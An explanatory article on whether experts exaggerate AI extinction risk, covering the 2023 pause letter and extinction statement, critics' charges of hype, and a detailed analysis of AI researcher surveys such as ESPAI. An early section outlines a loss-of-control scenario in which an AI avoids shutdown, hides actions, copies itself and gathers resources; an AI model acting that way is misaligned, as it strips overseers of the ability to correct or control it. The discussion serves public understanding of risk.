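# Public fear, expert warnings about artificial intelligence, and whether experts exaggerate the risks for publicity

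## What the dispute is about, and three meanings of "exaggerate"

Some people who study and build artificial intelligence warn that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Others, many of them in the same field, say these warnings go beyond the evidence. Many also suspect that the warnings are meant to attract investment by making AI sound powerful, or to give companies a say in how they are regulated. The dispute reached a wide public in 2023 and flared up again in September 2026. It is often hard to follow because people can mean different things when they call the warnings exaggerated.

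### What the warnings claim

The warnings mostly concern systems more capable than those now on sale. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

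*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make a biological agent, or they could lose control of the AI itself. Most of the argument is about the second path, which goes roughly like this. A company trains a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks. Training rewards results, and nobody can inspect the system well enough to be sure what aim it has learned, so the aim may differ somewhat from the intended one. In a weak system the difference is a nuisance, and engineers fix it. But a system that plans well over long periods would have reason to avoid shutdown and correction, because both would get in the way of almost any aim. It might hide some actions, copy itself to other computers, and gain access to money and equipment. If it also far outmatches its overseers, they may never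 regain control. People could then die as a side effect of whatever it is doing, or live on without a say in what happens, even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone.

Experts dispute nearly every step of this scenario. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large panel of researchers, found that some experts call loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The panel judged that the systems of the time were not capable of causing loss of control. Scribner notes the same judgment but adds that AI agents have since acted autonomously and maliciously in some cases.

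People in the field often summarize their view as p(doom), an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes such an outcome. Scribner's list of published figures starts with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anybody who gives such a figure is making "a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks doom "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. These figures are hard to compare because some people mean literal extinction and others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, and the list gives no end date for any of them.

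### From speculation to public statements

The central idea is much older than the companies that now repeat it. In a timeline of early writing on the subject, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Historians still disagree about how serious Turing was.

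The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a fair statement of the alignment problem decades before the term existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine can act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the harm is done. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war from war games, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if nobody can step in once the machine is running, its builders had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire".

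The statistician I. J. Good added recursive self-improvement. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before 2000, but nobody did. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) nevertheless opens with the hopeful claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of such a machine. None of these men had a superintelligence to sell, so the idea cannot have started as advertising for one, though it could have become advertising later.

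For most of the next sixty years, the subject was confined to a small circle of researchers, philosophers and enthusiasts. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs, and also asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in machine learning, were among the early signatories, and the number of signatures eventually passed 31,000. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that a few of the first signatures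 were fake, including those of LeCun and Xi Jinping.

Critics replied within days, including several whose work the letter cited. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply named after their paper on the dangers of language models, complained of "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted rules that force companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, told Reuters that the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also reports that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. On the blog AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor paired each danger in the letter with a present harm. The signatories feared floods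 of deliberate propaganda, for example, and *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* points instead to the news site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 articles and later found errors in 41 of them. The post also calls the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a technology's inflated claims.

The second document, the *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single 22-word sentence published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety on May 30, 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who head three frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders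 did not sign. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) compared the statement with the March letter, which had asked for far more and which executives of the major AI companies had not signed. The statement contains no probability, date or demand on any company, which made it easy for people with different views to sign but also makes it hard to say afterwards exactly what any of them had claimed.

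The statement drew suspicion the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute that Gebru founded, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it "a form of bluffing" and told the same magazine of the signatories, "They mean well. Most of them." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the statement as a "coming out" for people who had long voiced such worries in private.

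### Three charges in one word

Rushkoff's two remarks are hard to reconcile, since a person who is bluffing does not usually mean well. They are easier to reconcile if "exaggerate" has three meanings. It can mean saying more than one believes, which is insincerity; believing more than the evidence supports, which is error; or stressing a sincere and perhaps correct belief because one benefits from doing so, which is self-interested emphasis.

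A speaker can exaggerate in any one of these senses without the others. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence best supports a 5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. An executive who privately thinks the chance is 1% but tells a parliamentary committee 5% is insincere, even though the number is correct. A retired professor with nothing to sell who sincerely puts the chance at 60% is only mistaken. A founder who believes and says 5% is neither lying nor mistaken, but still exaggerates by raising extinction at every investor meeting and seldom mentioning fraud or lost jobs, because extinction makes the product sound powerful.

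Rushkoff's "bluffing" is a charge of insincerity, as is the phrase "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for a British campaign against AI companies. The relevant evidence is what the speakers said in private, what they said before they had a company, and what they gave up or refused to do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) proposed a blunt test of this kind on the day the statement came out. If the industry's leaders thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The leaders didn't, but Lazar and colleagues inferred that most signatories expected runaway AI to be some way off, not that they were lying. Conduct can only test a fairly specific belief,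 because someone who expects the danger in twenty years, or who thinks a rival would build the technology anyway, can keep the data centres running without contradiction. A frightened executive can also be insincere by playing down the danger in order to sound sensible.

Critics can accuse experts of error without doubting their honesty. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at some of the AI companies really believe AI could kill everyone, but he thinks they are wrong. He complains that they jump from a hostile superintelligence to human extinction without working out how the war would go. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of where opinions about AI risk diverge, sets out the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's version of this criticism premise by premise. Andreessen argues that the doom arguments yield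 no testable hypothesis, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that the story contradicts itself, because its machine is clever enough to destroy the world yet stupid enough to be derailed by a bug or a blindly followed rule.

The alleged contradiction is the weakest part of this argument. Wiener's bottle factory is good at making bottles, but making bottles was the wrong goal, and more skill would only have bankrupted the owner sooner. The point about testing is better. If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to check it, and the fact that it has not come true yet proves little. But many of the steps in the argument can be tested, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown or hide what they do, whether AI speeds up AI research, and whether the people making these forecasts have been right about nearer events. A confident assurance that there is no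 danger is no easier to test than the warning, and the speaker's financial interests have no bearing on whether either is true.

Self-interested emphasis is the subtlest charge, and probably the one most careful critics have in mind. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, written after a researcher's widely shared resignation from Anthropic that September, the Boston College communication professor Serazio (2026) grants that the risks may be real but holds that the warnings are still part of the sale, "intentional or not". New Lines Magazine's 2023 essay *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* similarly argued that alarm kept Musk and the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried in the press, but added that "they might actually believe it, too." Serazio's "intentional or not" makes the charge rather too broad, since a fire inspector's report may help sell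 sprinklers even if the inspector exaggerated nothing. To support the charge, a critic has to show that benefiting from the warnings changes what people say, for instance that warnings cluster around fundraising or pending laws, or that people with nothing to gain sound calmer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that the 2023 statement deserves to be taken seriously partly because many of its signatories are independent of industry. This is a reasonable answer to suspicion about their motives, but it does not show that they are right. Independence also comes in degrees. Gebru and colleagues describe academics in the field as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", and the Los Angeles Times quotes the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complaining that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque.

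Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, defines the related word "hype" as exaggeration of the positive aspects of science in ways that undermine the goals of communicating it. A prediction of extinction fits this definition only if its implication that the technology is powerful counts as positive. A critic who calls the prediction hype therefore has to show that the power is overstated too.

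Some of the 2023 objections were about priorities rather than exaggeration. Lazar and colleagues accepted that recent advances might have raised the chance of a rogue AI, but argued that other AI risks were as important and far more urgent, starting with people who use AI recklessly or maliciously. A warning could be honest, accurate and disinterested and still draw attention away from those risks, so findings about anyone's sincerity or forecasting record would not settle this disagreement.

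### Who "the experts" are

Reports of these warnings often refer to "AI experts", a phrase that can cover people with very different knowledge and interests. AI researchers in general publish work on machine learning, and most do not study catastrophes. Specialists in AI safety study how advanced systems might go wrong and know the arguments best. But many entered the field because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Leaders of frontier companies have the earliest access to unreleased systems and the most money at stake. The public has mostly heard about the danger from these three groups or from journalists.

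The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories shows how easily these groups get mixed together. Hassabis and Amodei, both chief executives, appear under "AI Scientists". So does Hendrycks, a safety specialist whose own organization ran the campaign. Altman appears under "Other Notable Figures", along with a congressman and the climate writer Bill McKibben. Each label is defensible, since Hassabis and Amodei did make their names in research, but a reader who counts the scientists will include some heads of AI companies. The press release also cites a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll measures how widespread the worry is, but it gives little evidence about whether the worry is justified.

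Marcus doubts the expertise of people who build AI systems for a different reason. They know how those systems work, but whether a superintelligent machine would cause human extinction also depends on how wars go and how societies hold up under attack. Marcus sees little sign that they know much about either. By that standard, none of the four groups is expert in the whole question.

A list of signatures also can't show how common a view is. Popular Science counted more than 350 names under the statement on its first day, but the field has many thousands of researchers, and those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign.

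## How AI researchers are asked for the odds of catastrophe

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can show how common a view is, as long as the researchers running it choose whom to ask before knowing anyone's views. The best-known survey of this kind in AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. They still seem to be unpublished, so the latest available results are from 2023.

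The 2023 survey wave also led to the January 2024 headlines that gave AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon afterwards, and AI Impacts has since answered most of them. Headlines seldom include the details needed to judge whether those answers are good enough.

### From the invitation to the question

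For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the addresses failed, which left 18,459 people. The survey ran from October 5 to 24, 2023, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey, which ran from June 12 to August 3, went to a random half of the authors at two of the conferences and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. The 2016 survey drew on the same two conferences.

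The experts in this survey are people who have recently published at selective machine-learning venues. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the pause letter, told Scientific American that the list of venues leaves out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. People who publish there might well have given lower estimates for extinction and higher ones for present harms, but this survey can't show whether they would have.

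The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Mentioning extinction might have made worried researchers more likely to open the email and skeptics more likely to delete it. But the email included some of the authors' names and affiliations and linked to earlier waves of the survey, so a curious recipient could have worked out that it would ask about risk.

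Payment served the same purpose, since it gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. It estimated that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the survey.

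Nearly every respondent was then asked two questions that mentioned extinction. For one question, respondents had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

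The other question had three versions, which software assigned at random. About half of the respondents estimated the probability that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A quarter answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. The last quarter estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Because the assignment was random, any large gap between the groups is probably a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of a question or the form of the answer.

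Only 655 people answered the hundred-year version because the survey did not show it to the other two thousand. This design has caused some confusion, since the low count can look like the result of refusals. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it.

### What the respondents answered

The table combines the 2023 results in Grace and colleagues with the means on the results page of AI Impacts.

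| Question in 2023 | People answering | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

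The median for the extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and in 2022. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years hardly changed. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between those two surveys, so if publicity had been frightening researchers, one would expect the numbers to have risen. The comparison is a little weak, since only 149 people answered one of the extinction questions in 2022 and 162 answered the other. But the median was already 5% in 2016, when few people outside the field had heard of the subject, so it is hard to attribute that figure to the publicity of 2023.

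Most respondents in 2023 were optimistic but unsure. About two-thirds (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and the median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. But 48% of these optimists still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely good one.

AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher can give that answer and still see a 5% chance of catastrophe, by believing that the danger is real but that most people are afraid of the wrong thing. Respondents were also asked about eleven worrying scenarios, and the largest share, 86%, thought false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme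 concern.

Seventy percent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but respondents disagreed about the speed of AI progress. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 27% chose the current pace, and 38% chose faster progress. These views may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the two surveys do not measure a trend.

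### Reading a median of 5%

Suppose ten researchers give the probability of catastrophe as 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 90%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is the sum, 163, divided by ten, or 16.3%. More than half of that sum comes from the one person who answered 90%. If that person had answered 40% instead, the mean would be 11.3%, but the median would still be 5%.

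These numbers are invented, but they have almost the same median and mean as the real answers to the most general extinction question. The real answers were also widely spread, with the middle half covering a range of 19 percentage points, according to the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). So people can correctly quote the survey as putting the risk at either 5%, the median, or 16%, the mean. The median better describes what a typical respondent thinks. The mean is the answer you would get on average if you picked respondents at random, and it matters more to anyone who thinks the worried minority might know something.

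A median of 5% means that at least half of the people who answered gave 5% or more. There is hardly any consensus on that figure, and it is not a measured rate like the share of drivers who crash in a year. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research with no special skill at forecasting, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth. Two of the three extinction questions have no end date, so the 5% is not a forecast for the next few decades.

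The survey is more useful as evidence about sincerity. The answers were anonymous and respondents received the same $50 whatever number they gave, so few of them could profit from giving a high one. Their answers therefore count against the idea that fear of extinction exists only where somebody profits from it, but they don't show whether the fear is justified or whether any particular executive is honest.

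The exact figure is also unreliable because the answers were inconsistent across versions of the question. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet respondents who saw the loss-of-control version gave a median of 10%, against 5% for the general version, and a higher mean as well. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to picture. The five-outcome question would be expected to draw the highest numbers, since it assumes that very powerful AI will exist and covers any extremely bad outcome, but its mean was the lowest of the four. People who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less room for a large number in any one of them. Typical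 respondents therefore seem to put the risk somewhere between a few percent and about 10%, and the answers are too inconsistent to support a more exact estimate.

### People who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If they would have answered differently from those who did, the results suffer from non-response bias. For example, if 290 of 1,000 researchers would give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 20% of them answer the survey but only 10% of the other 710 do, the survey gets 58 worried responses and 71 others. Its estimate of the share of AI researchers who see at least a 10% chance would then be 45%, when the true share is 29%.

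We can't tell from the response rate alone whether this happened. A rate of 15% is unremarkable for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Bias depends on whether people's opinions affect who answers, so a survey with a 60% response rate can still be badly biased, and one with a 10% rate can be fine if people didn't answer for unrelated reasons, such as being on holiday.

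The audience at a public event on existential risk from AI at Harvard University is an example of strong self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to a question adapted from ESPAI. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median, and their mean was 50.5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole difference, because the organizers changed the question's wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked it two years later.

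AI Impacts checked whether something similar had distorted its own sample by looking up public information about 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. Those who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for people who had studied in Europe or North America, so a sample with the right number of Asian researchers would have given slightly higher estimates. Mitchell, who ignored the invitation, suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. She was right, since researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. But 59% of them gave at least a 5% chance to the extremely bad outcome, almost the same as the 58% of all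 respondents. Among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field, the share was 48%.

Age, gender and citations are poor stand-ins for opinion, however, and at least one prominent skeptic declined to take part because of his opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he made that decision after reading the questions. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. Even if all of them would have given the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, the share giving it at least 5% would have fallen only from 58% to 49%. The other 15,000 or so people who didn't respond never opened the survey, so they could have known what was in it only from the authors' names, the links or an earlier wave.

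AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for people with whom it had come up in conversation a few times. Respondents who chose either of these gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", the in-depth group in which one would expect to find the campaigners and AI safety specialists.

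This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5%, since somebody who can't remember thinking about a danger is unlikely to fill in a survey to warn the world about it. But it also makes the 5% less impressive as expert judgment. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure can't owe much to study. Those who had thought more gave a higher figure, but that doesn't show whether careful thought raises or lowers estimates, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already worried tend to think more about what worries them.

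Some bias probably remains, and it would not need to be large to matter. If people who give the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true median would be below 5%. That is a much weaker bias than the one in the invented example. Regardless of any bias, about 1,560 published AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome on the scale of human extinction. Their answers disprove the claim, which Grace recalls people making, that nobody who works in AI worries about this.

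### Loaded questions and interested funders

Dietterich's main complaint was that AI Impacts asks many of its questions "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

He has a point about the five-outcome question. Somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, would put the risk from them at 0.5%, but the survey would record 5%. The three extinction questions make no such assumption, though, and their medians were just as high or higher. Respondents were free to answer 0. AI Impacts also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and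 inequality, before any mention of extinction. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because merely asking for the probability of an event can make it seem worth taking seriously.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invites "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, and that such vague ideas distract from urgent present problems. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. They are surely right that a bare 5% is of little help to an engineer or a legislator, who would need to know which systems are dangerous and what would make them safer. But the vagueness does not necessarily inflate the numbers, since the one version of the question that names a mechanism, the loss of control, drew the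 highest answers. Grace replies that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

The research's funding has also raised suspicion. The money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, which has ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that more and more people are reconsidering whether effective altruists should set the agenda for AI and its regulation. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to the respondents. She thinks it would be odd to spend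 $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

That argument works better against deliberate manipulation than against subtler influence. A funder can decide which surveys exist without touching the answers. If a foundation that worried mainly about discrimination had paid for the largest survey of AI researchers, the headlines of January 2024 might have been about discrimination. AI Impacts registered its analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymized answers, so a skeptic can check the numbers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2024) announced a report by Tom Adamczewski that reworked the data, along with open-source code. The choice of statistical method matters mostly for the survey's forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, which require fitting a curve to each person's answers. Anyone can find the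 median answer to the extinction questions by sorting the responses.

The critics have a stronger case against the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who sees a 1% chance that everybody dies and a separate 9% chance that people live on under the permanent control of machines should answer 10%. A newspaper that reports this as a 10% chance of extinction overstates the researcher's estimate tenfold. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to include any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity, and it now lists the ambiguity among the survey's main weaknesses. Nobody knows how much of the 5% estimate refers to literal extinction, but Grace says it may be only a small part. Some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers tend to express more concern about those.

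### Percentages and "1 in X"

All of these numbers also depend on people's ability to express a small chance as a percentage. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger and colleagues, describes an experiment that casts some doubt on that ability. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in different ways. Some first saw examples of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the others. A drop of that size would turn 5%, or 1 in 20, into roughly 1 in 20 million.

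If the same thing happened with AI researchers, the headline figure would fall almost to zero. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it would happen. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and those answers can hardly all be attempts to express a tiny probability. AI researchers are also more used to numbers than most college graduates, and Grace knows of only one experiment that has found such an extreme effect.

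The first of these replies assumes that people have a number in mind before they see the question. Many may not, especially those who can't remember ever thinking about the subject. They may have only a feeling, such as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", which they might write as 5% if the answer box has a percent sign, or as 1 in a million after reading about lightning. Neither answer would then be the true one, because they had no number in mind to report. The lightning example could lower people's estimates, and a percentage scale could raise them. Since the participants got the examples and the new format together, it isn't clear which made the difference.

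Grace also argues that if the effect were real and lasting, people who had thought a lot about AI risk would have come across other small probabilities and lowered their estimates. Instead, they give somewhat higher ones. But these people were largely already interested in the subject, so the comparison can't show how the lightning example would affect an ordinary machine-learning researcher. AI Impacts could test this by giving the example and the "1 in X" format to a random half of its next sample.

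## Why other surveys of experts give different answers

In ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both teams questioned thousands of people who publish on AI, less than a year apart. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give such an outcome at least a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

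### What the 3% counts

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Their list was broader than ESPAI's because it included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. The paper's response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey between June 20 and July 22, 2024. Only 5,318 finished, and the analysis covers the 4,260 who both finished and consented, or 4.3% of those invited.

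One of the questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In all, 3,718 people answered in their own words. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. They put 3.4% of the answers, about 126, under existential risk. A typical one was "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction".

No worry came close to a majority. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Scientific American reports that critics of the focus on extinction say it distracts from harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. But only 4.5% of these researchers named bias and 4.0% named privacy, hardly more than the 3.4% who named existential risk. AI researchers are clearly concerned about privacy despite the low figure, because when the same survey offered a list of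 possible harms to tick, the use of data without consent was among the three they chose most often. The low figure for existential risk likewise doesn't show that they are unconcerned about extinction.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided the answers into categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Permanent loss of control is an existential risk too, so at least some of those answers arguably belong with the 3.4%. Because one answer could fall into several categories, the combined share of all three could be anywhere from 4.0% to 8.4%. At 8.4%, it would rank fourth among the worries instead of sixteenth. Other categories could be merged too, and O'Donovan and colleagues point out that nearly a quarter of the answers concerned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Even if the combined share was 8.4%, few researchers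 named extinction or loss of control first.

### A small worry and a 5% chance

A person's main worry depends on how likely, how near and how bad a thing seems, whether anything can be done about it, and what they have recently read, while a probability estimate is supposed to depend only on how likely the thing is. A sixty-year-old asked what worries them most about their health may well say a bad knee, because it hurts every day. The same person may accept a doctor's estimate that they have a 5% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and take pills to reduce that risk.

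A researcher who expects AI to flood the next election with fake videos and also sees a 5% chance of human extinction this century can answer "misinformation" to O'Donovan and colleagues and "5%" to AI Impacts. ESPAI's respondents answered in much this way, since more of them worried about false information than about any other scenario on the list. If the two samples held similar views, the figures would be consistent as long as about one in seventeen of the people who see at least a 5% chance of extinction also ranked extinction first.

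The headline of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* continues "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support that answer, because respondents were asked only whether the threat worried them most, not whether it concerned them. The result does count against the belief that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, which someone who had heard about AI only from the best-known signatories of the 2023 statement might easily have formed. Company leaders who put extinction at the top of the list are therefore not speaking for most of the people who publish in their field. An open-ended question about worries can't settle whether those leaders overstate the probability.

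O'Donovan and colleagues complain that asking for probabilities, as ESPAI does, hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' opinions and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They are right that a respondent who considers extinction the wrong topic can't say so with a percentage. But asking people for the "one thing" that worries them most also hides a lot, because it leaves out their other worries. A better survey would ask the same people to rank their worries and to estimate probabilities.

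In the London survey, opinions about extinction were related to opinions about AGI. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Tech Brew (2025) reports that those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to favor fast development and to see more benefits than risks. Believing that the technology will be powerful seems to make people both more hopeful and more afraid, so a survey about hopes can find optimism and a survey about fears can find worry among the same people. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarize, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

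Experts had a similar dispute in 2016, after Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing, not danger, and that people can worry now about something they expect in thirty or forty years. Their argument was stronger, because "more than 25 years" could mean 2042 or the year 3000, and neither date shows whether superintelligence would be dangerous.

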